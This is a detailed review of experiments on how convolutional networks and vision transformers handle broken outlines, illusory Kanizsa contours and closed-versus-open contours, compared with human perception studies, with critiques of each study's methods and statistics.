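The length of the straight pieces may matter more. At 30% deletion, the example octagon keeps strokes 35 pixels long when its corners are erased and arms 17.5 pixels long when its sides are erased. Filters that respond to lines at a particular angle would get a clearer signal from the longer strokes. If so, the network relies on the sides, as Tang and Ley think, but partly because this way of erasing corners leaves longer straight lines.

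The vision transformer scored similarly whether corners or sides were erased, so not every network in the experiment showed a preference for sides. It may use something that both versions preserve, such as the arrangement of the pieces. It could also use corners in some figures and sides in others, or both kinds of damage could lower its scores equally for unrelated reasons. The similar scores are consistent with all three explanations.

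### Fractals and heat maps

Tang and Ley also tested whether the effect depends on pretraining by replacing the photographs with fractals, computer-generated images in which similar forms recur at smaller and smaller scales. Fractals contain no animals, furniture or street scenes, so a network pretrained on them learns different features before it is shown any polygons.

At 30% deletion, the fractal-pretrained network scored 73% with the sides broken and 69% with the corners missing, while the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 scored 60% and 91%. Averaged over both kinds of damage, the two networks scored about the same, 71% and 75.5%, so fractal pretraining did not make the network much better or worse at handling gaps in general. But the ImageNet-pretrained network did 31 points better with the corners missing than with the sides broken, whereas the fractal-pretrained network did 4 points worse,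 a difference small enough that another training run might reverse it.

Tang and Ley give opposite descriptions of the effect of fractal pretraining in their list of contributions and their results section. The accuracy figures are a better guide than either description. They suggest that the reliance on sides comes at least partly from what a network learned before it was shown any polygons, so it is hard to treat this reliance as a basic property of neural networks.

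To see which regions the networks used, Tang and Ley made heat maps with a method called Grad-CAM. It starts from the score for one class, such as "octagon", and calculates how much that score would change if each unit in a late convolutional layer became slightly more active. A layer of this kind contains many feature maps, one for each learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the calculated effects within each map to get a single weight a_k for map A_k. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

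heat at a position = max(0, sum over k of a_k × A_k at that position)

The last step enlarges the result and lays it over the picture, so bright areas mark places that count in favour of the chosen class.

These maps are too coarse to settle a question about corners and sides. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 has a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, each covering a square 32 pixels wide. In the example octagon, a corner is 25 pixels from the middle of the nearest side, so one bright cell can cover both. Units this late in the network also take input from a much larger part of the picture than their own square, so a bright spot on a corner may depend on strokes farther away.

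A finer heat map would still show only where the useful evidence lies. A bright corner could mean that the network uses the angle there, the slant of one arm or an unconnected line end. When a network calls nearly everything a square, a map for "square" shows what supports its default answer. Heat maps can suggest which parts to erase next, but erasing them and measuring the change in accuracy, as the polygon experiment does, is the stronger test.

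### Do networks really do the opposite of people?

The polygon experiment had no human participants. Tang and Ley took their human baseline from a timed test, described by Biederman in 1987, in which people named 18 drawings of objects. They plotted this baseline against the results of only one of the four networks, MLP-Mixer. The human and network results therefore differ in the pictures used, the task and the time available.

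Whether the corners or the sides are erased strongly affects people and ResNet-18 at different levels of damage. People were much less accurate without the corners than without the sides only when 65% of the contour was missing and they had 100 milliseconds to look. At 60% deletion, ResNet-18 is already near chance, with no meaningful difference between corners and sides. Its large difference comes at 30%, whereas the position of the gaps made only a slight difference to people's accuracy at 25% and 45%. People and ResNet-18 therefore don't show strong effects in opposite directions at either level of damage.

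The time limit adds another difficulty, because people who see a drawing for 100 milliseconds may not have finished filling in the gaps, which Biederman thought takes around 200 milliseconds. A network has no time limit and does the same amount of computation for a broken octagon as for a whole one.

Viewing time can change which kind of damage impairs recognition more. In another experiment in the same article, Biederman's team either removed whole parts of an object or removed the same amount of contour from the middles of its lines. When people saw the drawings for 65 milliseconds, they named objects with missing parts faster and more accurately, but at 200 milliseconds they were faster with the broken lines. Whether a network's results match human results can therefore depend on how long people saw the images. When people had up to five seconds to look at outlines of everyday objects,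 they did slightly better without the corners, and the ResNet-18 result went in the same direction.

Tang and Ley also borrow Biederman's word "nonrecoverable" for figures that have lost their corners, even though these polygons have none of the false joins in his nonrecoverable drawings. Nothing in his data suggests that people would also fail on the polygons, although a reader who knows how badly they did on his drawings could easily expect it.

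Unlike people, the networks had no practice with gaps in polygons. This could explain why their results differed from people's, even if there is no basic difference in how the two perceive shape.

An older experiment shows that networks can depend on corners. In *A Neural Net Investigation of Vertices as Image Primitives in Biederman's RBC*, Farid, Provan and Fontaine (1993) trained small networks on drawings of 30 by 30 pixels. The networks took in each image one row at a time and had recurrent links, which carry activity from one step to the next. The team trained a separate network for each of five objects (a chair, a cup, a lamp, a house and a teddy bear) to distinguish it from random patterns with the same number of black pixels. The objects appeared in shifted positions, with up to 15% of the contour missing at random.

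Farid and colleagues then erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the contour, either at the corners or in the middles of the lines. They scored how far each network's output was from the correct output, so lower is better. The intact chair scored 3.0. With 65% of its contour erased, it scored 2.7 if the corners remained and 64.4 if they were missing. The other four objects also scored worse without their corners at 65%, though the difference was small for the teddy bear, which scored 7.3 with its corners and 11.9 without them.

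They overstate the result when they say that the network could not recognise objects with as little as 25% of the contour missing at the corners. At that level, only the cup had clearly failed, with a score of 93. The other four objects scored about as well as they did with the same amount missing from the middles of their lines.

These networks are also weak evidence that corner reliance arises naturally, because Farid and colleagues built several designs to find one that emphasised corners. Only the four-layer design depended on them. The simpler three-layer networks relied on vertical lines and could identify a truck from those alone. The experiment does establish that a network can be affected in the same direction as people, and that its design can determine whether it is. The random gaps in training may also have helped, since the 2023 networks had nothing like them.

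The polygon experiment still shows that networks that are almost perfect on whole polygons can lose much of their accuracy when the outlines have gaps, even though the number of sides can still be worked out. At moderate damage, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 loses far more accuracy from gaps in the middles of the sides than from gaps at the corners. It is unknown whether people would show the opposite pattern on the same figures.

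### Work since 2023

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between erasing polygons' corners and erasing their sides, with either networks or people. In the nearest follow-up, *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues erased only the middles of the sides and did not test people. The networks' accuracy fell sharply with just 10% of the contour removed.

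More recent work on whole shapes gives a reason to doubt that the networks of 2023 represent current ones. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) used 11 four-sided figures, ranging from a square to irregular shapes. The human data came from a task in which people had picked the odd shape out of a group. Their speed and accuracy show how different two shapes look to them, since an odd shape is easier to find when it looks less like the rest. For each network, the researchers measured the distance between its internal vectors for the same pairs of shapes, then correlated these distances with the differences people perceived.

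The best networks reached a correlation of almost 0.9 with people. A model that lists geometric properties, such as right angles and parallel sides, reached 0.68. Every network trained on the standard ImageNet dataset did worse than that model, while every network trained on LAION-2B, the largest dataset in the comparison, did substantially better. The amount of training data predicted the match with people far better than anything else the researchers examined. The number of parameters in a network, which ranged from 20 million to 7 billion, had no measurable effect.

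This comparison is somewhat generous to the networks, because Pajot and colleagues used whichever layer of each one matched people best. They also showed only whole figures in this task, and a network can judge that a rhombus looks more like a parallelogram than a square does, as people do, and still fail when half the rhombus is missing. But an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 is the kind of network that did badly in this comparison, so its behaviour on broken octagons may be a poor guide to how networks with far more training data behave. Anyone could test this, because the polygon images and the program that makes them are public.

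### The missing human experiment

People need to see the same polygons as the networks. After practising only on whole figures, as the networks did, they would choose among the six shape names. The experimenter would erase 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the contour, at the corners or in the middles of the sides, and include whole figures as a baseline. Each image would appear for 100 or 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask. A separate group would see the images with no time limit.

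This is a small experiment by the standards of the field. Six shapes, two kinds of deletion, four levels and two viewing times make 96 combinations. Each person would complete ten trials of each combination and 120 with whole figures. That makes 1,080 trials, which would take about 45 minutes at two and a half seconds each. With 40 people, random variation between trials would give the average difference between corner and side deletion a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points at any one level and viewing time. Real differences between people would add to that, but an effect close to ResNet-18's 31 points would still be easy to detect. Lonnqvist and colleagues ran a study on this scale with fragmented pictures of objects, testing 50 people and over 1,000 models on the same task.

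Two extra sets of images would make the results easier to interpret. One would match the width of the gaps instead of the length of the missing contour. For a polygon with N sides, this means multiplying the proportion deleted from the sides by cos(180° / N). A triangle with 50% corner deletion would then be paired with a triangle with 25% side deletion, and an octagon with 50% corner deletion with an octagon with 46% side deletion. If the difference between corners and sides disappeared in these images, gap width would explain it.

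The other set would contain the same pieces in random positions and directions. People could still identify an octagon by counting eight scattered strokes, even though the strokes no longer form one. With unlimited time, they might score almost as well on the scattered pieces as on the proper figures, which would suggest that they were counting. When an image is shown for 100 milliseconds, people can hardly count to seven or eight, so good performance on the proper figures should depend on something else. Angles alone could help when the corners survive, so both kinds of deletion need a scattered version. Scattering would also remove the original spacing between neighbouring corners, which Dickinson and colleagues found to be enough for people to distinguish nearly circular shapes.

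Each network should also be trained several times from different random starting points, to distinguish a difference of 4 points from chance. Some versions should be trained on polygons with small gaps at random places in their outlines, as the 1993 networks were. This would expose them to loose line ends without biasing them toward corners or sides. If the advantage after corner deletion then disappeared, unfamiliarity with gaps would be the likely cause of that advantage.

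Accuracy alone would miss an important difference, the size of the errors. If a person calls a heptagon an octagon and a network calls it a square, both answers lower accuracy equally, but the person is off by one side and the network by three. Someone who recognised the other four shapes perfectly but guessed between heptagon and octagon would score 83%, with an average error of 0.17 sides. A network that always answered "square" would have an average error of 1.83 sides, barely better than the 1.94 for random guessing.

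It would also help to know whether people and networks fail on the same images. Athreya and Malladi measure this with a score called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, a person and a network agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 70% of the images right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the images, and kappa would be zero. If they agreed on 79%, kappa would be 0.5. The score between two people is a realistic target for a network, because people also differ in which images they get wrong. When Athreya and Malladi applied this measure to filled silhouettes of objects, 34 of 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

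A network does the opposite of people if people score higher with the corners present and the network scores higher with them missing, on the same images and at the same level of damage. If people also did better without the corners at 30% deletion, ResNet-18 would resemble them in this respect, contrary to what Tang and Ley assumed. The human result could also reverse between viewing times of 100 and 750 milliseconds, as it did when Biederman's team compared missing parts with broken lines. A network could then resemble people after a brief look but differ from them after a longer one.

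## Gaps, closure and illusory contours

ResNet-18's poor scores on broken polygons suggest that it doesn't fill in the missing contour, but a network could complete an octagon internally and still give the wrong answer at the last step. Researchers have looked for more direct signs of closure, the human tendency to see an incomplete figure as a complete, closed one. They disagree about whether networks have it, largely because they measure different things, and the same network often passes one test and fails another.

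### Completing a shape and seeing an edge

The best-known test figure is the Kanizsa triangle, which the Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa described in 1955. It consists of three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, like Pac-Man. When the wedges face each other, people see a white triangle lying on top of three whole discs. The triangle seems to have crisp edges, called illusory contours, even in the blank spaces between the discs, where the image contains no edges. Turning the discs so that the wedges point elsewhere makes the triangle disappear.

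*Finding Closure* describes two ways that people complete this figure. In modal completion, they see the edges of the white triangle. In amodal completion, they take the discs to continue behind the triangle, without seeing the hidden parts. Amodal completion also occurs in daily life, as when a lamp post hides the middle of a parked car and people still take it to be one car.

When an octagon's outline has gaps, people can tell how the line continues, but they don't see ink in the gaps. Kim and colleagues treat such drawings as shapes behind an object that happens to be invisible. A network might therefore recognize broken octagons well and still not respond to the illusory edges that people see in a Kanizsa triangle.

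### Comparing activity inside a network

Kim and colleagues, whose full study appeared in 2021, looked for closure in Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They showed it complete triangles, triangles with only the three corners left, and the same corners each turned out of place. They scored the network with the subtraction of cosine similarities that *Finding Closure* later adopted:

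closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

Similarities of 0.90 and 0.82, for example, give a closure score of 0.08. A score of zero means lining up the corners made no difference.

The complete triangle always had a different tilt from the fragments. Otherwise the aligned corners could have matched it better simply by covering the same pixels. The corners of each triangle were 116 pixels apart, and each fragment kept 3 to 29 pixels of line on either side of its corner, so at least half of every side was missing.

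To see what closure would look like on this measure, the team trained small networks on the test pictures. One learned to tell complete and aligned triangles from disordered ones, and its score rose steadily as the fragments grew longer. Another learned only to tell black backgrounds from white, and its score stayed at zero. Inception's score rose like the first network's, although nobody had trained Inception on triangles.

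Closure depended heavily on the kind of training. The same architecture showed no closure after training on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed weak closure before any training and after training on photographs with random labels. Small networks that connect every unit to every pixel showed none, even when they classified photographs as well as small convolutional networks did. Kim and colleagues concluded that closure can arise from a convolutional design combined with training on natural images, without anyone building it in.

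This is good evidence that ordinary training makes a network sensitive to how fragments line up, but weaker evidence that the network fills anything in. In both the complete triangle and the aligned version, each corner points away from the centre. A network could score higher by detecting that arrangement without joining the corners.

A score of zero is also less decisive than Kim and colleagues think. They argue that no later stage could treat the aligned corners like a triangle unless those corners were more similar to the complete triangle than the disordered ones were. But suppose a layer has two units, which respond (1, 1) to the complete triangle, (1, 0) to the aligned corners and (0, 1) to the disordered ones. The complete triangle's similarity to each set of corners is 0.71, so closure is zero. A later unit that receives input only from the first unit would still respond identically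 to the complete triangle and the aligned corners, and not at all to the disordered ones.

### One laboratory, two verdicts

A group at KU Leuven in Belgium ran two broader studies on the same nine convolutional networks in 2024. The group concluded in one study that the networks do not show closure, and in the other that most of them do, at least on some tests.

In the study with the negative result, Zhang and colleagues kept the networks' existing weights fixed and trained only a new final layer. This layer learned to distinguish ten polygons, with 3 to 12 sides, using 320 intact images. Each polygon appeared at eight angles, in two positions and on two background colours. The researchers then applied side deletion in steps of 10%.

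The researchers reasoned that if a network had closure, its accuracy should remain stable as the gaps grew. Accuracy stayed well above the 10% chance level until 20% to 30% of the contour was missing. They admit this could be a sign of completion, but they gave more weight to the sharp fall in accuracy when the first 10% of the contour was removed.

That fall is hard to interpret because many of the networks could not reliably classify even the whole figures. VGG16 and SqueezeNet classified about 90% of them correctly, but EfficientNet and MobileNet only 40% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low scores to these two networks' simpler design. Brief training is another likely cause, since the new layer received only 250 updates (25 passes through 320 images in batches of 32). ResNet-50 passes 2,048 numbers to its final layer, which is normally more than enough to fit 320 labels perfectly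 if training is long enough, yet it scored only a little over 70%.

The networks had trained on the same images of whole polygons that appeared in the test, so the step from 0% to 10% both introduced gaps and replaced familiar images with new ones. Testing whole polygons at new angles and positions would have separated the two effects. The training images also had little variety. A 12-sided figure looks the same after every second 15-degree turn, so at the angles that the paper lists, the networks had only eight different pictures of it. Even people would surely struggle to tell 11 sides from 12.

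*Finding Closure* repeated the triangle test of Kim and colleagues on the nine frozen networks, without any additional training, then replaced the corner fragments with the discs of a Kanizsa triangle. It also used a measure based on an odd-one-out task. Adding the same parts to two patterns often makes them easier for people to tell apart, if the additions complete a good shape in only one of them.

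For this test, the team started with two pictures that each contained two opposite corner pieces, and added the same two further pieces to both. In one picture the four pieces now formed a square, while in the other they did not line up. The score compares the distance between the network's vectors for the two four-piece pictures with the distance for the two-piece pictures:

configural score = (distance with four pieces − distance with two) / (distance with four pieces + distance with two)

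If the distance grows from 4 to 6, the score is 2/10, or 0.2. A positive score means the added pieces made the two pictures more different to the network, as they do for people. The test used line fragments and Kanizsa discs.

| Network | Line triangles, similarity | Kanizsa triangles, similarity | Line squares, configural | Kanizsa squares, configural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | yes | small | yes | yes |
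| DenseNet-121 | small | small | yes | yes |
| AlexNet | small | no | yes | yes |
| ResNet-50 | no | no | yes | yes |
| MobileNet V3 | no | small | yes | yes |
| EfficientNet B0 | yes | small | yes | no |
| ShuffleNet V2 | yes | small | yes | no |
| Inception V3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | yes | small | no | no |

Every network passes at least one of the tests with line fragments, but only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 pass all four, and the paper identifies these two as showing closure. This overstates the result for DenseNet-121. Its fitted similarity score for line triangles rises by 0.0006 for each extra pixel of visible edge, or about 0.016 from the shortest fragments to the longest, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the five networks with the clearest effect, the score rises by at least 0.078. With a large set of images, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant, and several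 of the "small" entries in the table are tiny effects of this kind.

VGG16's best average configural score on Kanizsa squares is also small, at 0.034, which means the added discs moved the two pictures about 7% farther apart. DenseNet-121 reached 0.455 on line squares, where the distance between the pictures grew to about 2.7 times its original size.

How much missing contour VGG16 can complete depends on the test. It showed closure for triangles with up to 90% of the sides missing, but for line squares only up to 20%. The triangles always lacked at least half of each side, while the squares lacked between 10% and 90%. When more than half of each side was missing from the line squares, eight of the nine networks had negative configural scores.

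These differences largely explain how one laboratory could reach both conclusions. The similarity test compares a broken figure with a jumbled one, while the polygon test requires the network to distinguish a broken figure from nine other polygons. Suppose a broken nonagon has a similarity of 0.90 to a whole nonagon, and its jumbled pieces have a similarity of only 0.82. The network then has a closure score of 0.08, as in the earlier example. But if the broken nonagon has a similarity of 0.92 to a whole decagon, a classifier that picks the most similar shape will call it a decagon, even though the network shows closure.

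The weak results with Kanizsa figures have several possible explanations. *Finding Closure* suggests that convolutional networks may be better at amodal than at modal completion. It also points out that networks process the large black discs as part of the image. A complete triangle has no such discs, so they could obscure a faint response to the illusory edges. A score near zero may therefore be due more to the image than to the network.

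The paper also compares its results with Brain-Score, a public rating of how well networks match recordings from brains. The five networks that passed the test with Kanizsa squares are the five with the highest ratings for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. If passing the test were unrelated to the V1 rating, this split would happen by chance once in 126 cases. But the lowest rating among the five is 0.497 and the highest among the others is 0.496, so a slightly different rating could have broken the pattern.

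### Which pixels decide the answer

A more demanding test is whether a network uses the illusory contour to reach its answer. Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) tested this with Kanizsa squares in *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*. Rotating the four discs slightly makes the square's left and right sides seem to bulge outwards or curve inwards, producing what psychologists call "fat" and "thin" squares. People easily tell them apart, apparently because they see the curved sides.

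The team replaced AlexNet's final layer with a single unit and trained it on 22,000 fat and thin squares with their curved sides drawn in. The network then misclassified 2.7% of new squares of the same kind. The main test used the classification image technique, which relies on random noise and requires both right and wrong answers. The team therefore lowered the contrast until AlexNet was right about 75% of the time. They ran 100,000 trials with the sides drawn and 100,000 with only the discs.

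If the sides matter to AlexNet, noise that happens to trace part of the fat curve should make it more likely to answer "fat". This happened when the sides were drawn in. With only the discs present, pixels on the discs still affected its answers, but pixels in the spaces between them had no visible effect. In similar maps that Gold and colleagues made from people's answers in 2000, pixels in those spaces did have an effect. AlexNet could accurately sort the discs into fat and thin, but it apparently used only their tilt.

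In a purely linear system, each pixel would have the same influence whatever else was in the picture, so AlexNet's two maps would match. They differ, so noise between the discs affected its answer only when there was a real line for the noise to strengthen or weaken. In people, noise in that space affects the answer even when only the discs are present.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a linear system, although early checks without this assumption gave similar results. The people in the older study saw each square for only 500 milliseconds. With unlimited time they might have judged the tilt of the discs too, though Baker and colleagues think this unlikely because judging tilt is harder. The experiment also tested only one network, from 2012.

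AlexNet also passed the configural test with Kanizsa squares in *Finding Closure*. The two results are compatible because AlexNet's internal activity can differ more between aligned and misaligned discs than expected from the separate pieces, without AlexNet responding to the space between the discs as though it contained an edge. It is reasonable to say that Baker and colleagues tested for perception of an illusory contour, but that description is too strong for what the configural score measures.

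Baker and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may lack illusory contours because it has no feedback, or because the photographs it learned from rarely show partly hidden objects. But a lack of feedback doesn't always prevent a network from joining fragments. *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which purely feedforward networks learned to link separate pieces of edge. Baker and colleagues also leave open the possibility that AlexNet completes shapes amodally but not modally. It would still differ from people, in whom both kinds of completion seem to depend on a common process.

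Networks can be trained to judge Kanizsa figures. Ehrensperger, Stabinger and Rodríguez Sánchez (2019), in *Evaluating CNNs on the Gestalt Principle of Closure*, trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet to distinguish correct Kanizsa triangles from faulty ones, using 30,000 training images per task. The faulty triangles had a wedge of the wrong width, discs turned the wrong way, or a disc in the wrong place. Learning to detect all three faults took AlexNet 140 passes through the training images and GoogLeNet 99. On a set of handwritten digits, AlexNet needed 1 pass and GoogLeNet 12.

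A network can detect a wrong wedge or a turned disc by examining each disc separately, but to detect a misplaced disc it has to relate the discs to one another. Networks trained on either of the local faults had error rates at or near 50%, which is chance, when tested on misplaced discs. Training on misplaced discs generalized much better. After it, AlexNet had an error rate of 10.1% on turned discs and GoogLeNet 14.5%, although neither had been trained on turned discs.

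This transfer suggests that the networks had learned more than the correct spacing between discs, because turning a disc leaves the spacing unchanged. They probably detected whether the edges of neighbouring wedges lined up. Ehrensperger and colleagues take this to mean that the networks use closure, but detecting alignment does not require any contour between the edges. The noise method would be a good way to test whether these trained networks, unlike AlexNet in the fat and thin task, respond to the empty space.

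### Models that learn by restoring missing patches

Almost all of these networks learned by classifying photographs. A masked autoencoder instead learns by reconstructing hidden patches of each photograph from the patches that remain. This is a form of self-supervised learning, in which the images themselves provide the right answers, so nobody has to label them. Because these models are trained to fill in gaps, they are an obvious place to look for closure.

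*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined vision transformers trained in this way. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called attention heads, and each head mixes information between image patches differently. The researchers summarised the activity of certain heads as three numbers per patch and displayed them as a colour. Patches inside a proper Kanizsa triangle had a different colour from those outside it, but not when the discs were misaligned.

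These pictures show that the illusory triangle can affect a model's activity across a whole region, including blank patches. But they come from selected heads, so they don't show how common the pattern is or whether the model uses it. A convolutional network trained to restore images also had activity that separated objects from backgrounds, which suggests that the training matters at least as much as the transformer design.

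The DiSRT test uses photographs to compare kinds of training quantitatively. Each trial shows an ordinary photograph and two synthetic versions that keep its local textures but scramble the layout. The task is to pick the odd one out, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. Thirty-two people completed 16,800 trials. They saw each set of images for 800 milliseconds and then had another 1,200 milliseconds to answer. A model's answer was the image whose internal vector was least similar to the other two.

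Most models trained to classify ImageNet scored below people, while some trained to restore images scored above them. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, also did well. Further training on classification lowered the scores of the self-supervised models, whichever method had produced them. In one such network, setting all but the strongest 20% to 30% of the activity in certain layers to zero raised the score from 69.8 to 94.6. The network evidently still contained the information about layout, but the weaker activity had obscured it in the final comparison.

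The result above human level is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers told people only to choose the most different image and gave them no feedback. They also generated the synthetic images by refining random noise, and to save time they stopped after 10 steps instead of 100. Leftover noise in both synthetic images could make the photograph stand out regardless of layout. Above all, Li and colleagues themselves say that DiSRT doesn't test closure directly, and that they found only a correlation between sensitivity to layout and the Kanizsa patterns.

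They also found that in transformers trained to classify, some early layers scored almost 100% on DiSRT, but the score declined towards the output. Kim and colleagues had likewise found somewhat stronger closure in the middle layers of Inception than in its last ones. *Finding Closure* took its vectors from the last layers or close to them, so it may have missed completion that was present in earlier layers and then weakened.

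A masked autoencoder outputs an image, so researchers can also see directly how it completes a contour. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) hid one segment of a broken contour and rotated five more distant segments, leaving the hidden segment's two neighbours unchanged. The model's reconstruction of the hidden segment often became fainter or more blurred. Because the neighbours stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than a similarity score that the model uses the contour's global shape.

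The team then continued to train two copies of one model, one on 100,000 photographs and the other on texforms, scrambled versions of the same photographs that keep texture and some coarse form but disrupt the objects. Both copies then filled in the gaps of 20 Kanizsa squares, some with curved sides. The team scored the restored edges from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the expected ones. The copy trained on photographs averaged 0.516 and the copy trained on texforms 0.263. Training on images with coherent objects therefore helps to maintain this kind of completion, although even the better copy misplaced or missed many edges. Because there was only one copy of each kind, some of the difference could be due to chance differences in training.

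The researchers hid one arm of a cross. A model can fill the gap by continuing the nearby straight edge, which leaves no arm, or by adding an arm to match the opposite side. The copy trained on photographs usually added the arm. Its average squared error was 0.073 when measured against the symmetrical cross and 0.269 against the straight edge. The copy trained on texforms almost always drew the straight edge, with an error of 0.247 against the cross and 0.007 against the straight edge.

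The cross comes from a 2016 study by the psychologists Carrigan, Palmer and Kellman, which Baker and colleagues cite as evidence that people's more basic and automatic response is to continue the local edge. If they are right, the model trained on scrambled images completes the cross more like a person does than a model that gives the symmetrical answer. Li and colleagues did not test people, so their experiment can't settle which answer is more human. It does show that "uses global shape" and "resembles human vision" are separate claims.

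### Changing the activity inside a model

A similarity score shows that two pictures produce similar activity in the model, but that similarity may not affect the model's answer. To test whether a piece of activity matters, researchers can change it while keeping the picture the same and see whether the answer changes.

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, tested how BEiT completes a partly hidden shape. BEiT is a transformer that restores hidden patches of an image by choosing from a fixed set of visual tokens, which represent small image pieces. The study used 10,000 pictures of black darts, four-sided shapes like an arrowhead with a notch in the back, and hid the notch. BEiT could either restore the notch as white background or fill it with black, which would turn the dart into a triangle. The choice depends on figure-ground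 organisation, meaning which areas belong to the object and which to the background. People tend to treat convex areas as the object. BEiT also favoured the convex answer and filled in the notch.

To find out where this preference came from, the researchers calculated how much each attention head pushed the output towards black tokens and how much towards white ones:

head's contribution = push towards black − push towards white

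In BEiT's first layer, an attention head labelled L0H9 pushed the prediction slightly but consistently towards black. Later heads pushed in both directions, and a clear preference for black emerged only in the last layer. When the researchers multiplied L0H9's output by 0.3 and changed nothing else, BEiT's predictions shifted from the filled triangle to the notched dart.

L0H9 therefore contributes to how BEiT completes these shapes. Comparing vectors could not have established this. It is less clear whether the head specifically favours convex shapes, because the answer with the notch also leaves the hidden area white. If weakening L0H9 only made BEiT less likely to draw anything black, the result would look the same. Testing white darts on a black background would distinguish the two explanations. Arnold and Gröbner also tried several heads, with 41 multipliers between −2 and 2, so the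 striking effect of one head at 0.3 should be tested again on new shapes. They say that other models need testing.

*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) used stronger controls to study a related ability in seven vision transformers. It trained a classifier that uses a model's activity for two patches to judge whether they belong to the same object. The pictures contained two identical coloured blobs, so the classifier could not rely on colour or shape. It did better on whole blobs than on blobs whose patches had been rotated or shuffled, which suggests that a continuous outline helps the model to group patches. It still did far better than chance on the scrambled blobs, so the outline was only one of the cues.

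They then searched for attention heads that respond to continuous outlines. For each head, they measured how strongly the neighbouring patches attended to one patch on the edge of a blob, and divided this by the same measure after they rotated that patch to break the outline. Most of the heads they found were in the first four layers, and largely the same heads stood out for blobs, open curves and objects from photographs.

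Replacing the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average value reduced the classifier's accuracy more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones. General damage to the model should have affected both. Removing random heads often, but not always, had a less selective effect. The researchers measured these effects with their own classifier, so it remains unclear how much the heads affect the models' own outputs.

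In the 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues, the model had to restore hidden segments in a picture it generated. The researchers ranked 128 attention heads by their influence on contour completion, using one set of pictures, and then switched off the highest-ranked heads on another set. Misaligning the visible segments raised the average error in the restored segment from 0.056 to 0.082. Switching off eight heads, with the segments still aligned, produced more than half of that increase. The 16 heads that mattered most for this task included none of the 16 that mattered most for placing the edges of Kanizsa squares. The researchers warn that this does not prove the model has separate mechanisms for the two tasks, because the tasks also differ in their pictures and scoring. The result does make it risky to treat success with simple gaps as evidence about illusory contours, or the reverse.

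No one seems to have run such an intervention on Tang and Ley's broken polygons. In a model that restores hidden patches, an experimenter could weaken the attention heads that respond to continuous outlines, then test whether the model can restore the missing middle of an octagon's side. If it no longer could, but could still restore a patch of plain texture, that would be much better evidence of contour completion than a similarity score.

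## Telling closed outlines from open ones

Funke and colleagues tested the ability to notice gaps in an outline, whereas the experiments on closure looked for a tendency to fill them in. The task was to decide whether a picture contained a closed contour, which *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* defines as one that has no gaps and whose curvature adds up to 360 degrees.

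Funke and colleagues expected convolutional networks to do badly. Checking that a line closes seems to require following it all the way round and combining information from distant parts of the picture, and in 2020 many researchers thought these networks relied mainly on local features. The network they tested was almost perfect, so they ran further tests to find out whether it had learned what a closed shape is.

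### One outline among loose lines

Each picture was 256 pixels wide, with black lines on a grey background. The main outline had three to nine straight sides. To draw it, a program chose random directions from a central point, placed a corner at a random distance in each direction and joined the corners. For an open outline, it placed two points along one of the directions, 20 to 50 pixels apart, and left the space between them empty. The program then added 10 to 25 flankers, distracting lines made of one or two straight pieces. Every open picture had a closed partner with the same flankers and almost the same outline.

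Nineteen people saw two pictures in a row, for 100 milliseconds each, and reported which one contained the closed outline. They were right 88.4% of the time. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on 14,000 of these pictures was right 99.95% of the time.

The two scores are hard to compare, because people knew that exactly one of their two pictures was closed, while the network judged each picture alone. Signal detection theory, a standard account of such decisions, gives a conversion for an unbiased observer:

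one-picture accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(two-picture accuracy) / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. An accuracy of 88.4% with two pictures corresponds to about 80% with one. But people also had only a tenth of a second per picture and would surely have made fewer mistakes with more time.

### Changing the lines

Funke and colleagues then tested the network on 15 altered sets of pictures without training it any further.

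| Change to the pictures | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No flankers; more sides; flankers with one long and one short piece | Stayed high |
| Curved outlines 50 or 100 pixels across; curved outlines with open curved flankers or a dashed closed one | Stayed high |
| Curved outlines 150 pixels across | Dropped moderately |
| Lines without the soft grey pixels along their edges | Dropped |
| Three changes of line width; two changes of line colour; dashed curved outlines | Near chance |

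A thicker line encloses a shape just as well as a thin one, so a network that had learned what "closed" means should not fall to chance accuracy when the thickness changes. People scored 90.5% when the lines were white instead of black. Funke and colleagues report human scores only for that altered set and assume that people would do well on the others.

The assumption is reasonable for line width but less so for the dashed outlines. Each "closed" dashed outline had 20 small gaps, and each "open" one had an additional large gap. "Closed" is the right answer only if the viewer treats the small gaps as filled, so this set partly tests closure in the earlier sense.

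Three of the seven sets on which the network did well also provide weak evidence, because they contained no flankers. Any loose line end in these sets showed that the outline was open, so the network could have passed by detecting line ends.

A model can also score poorly because of its final decision step alone, which may be why ResNet-18 called nearly every damaged polygon a square. In the closed-outline test, the model's answer depended on whether a single number was above or below zero. Funke and colleagues therefore tried 100 cutoffs on each altered set of pictures and kept the best, so scores near chance mean that no single cutoff separated closed outlines from open ones well.

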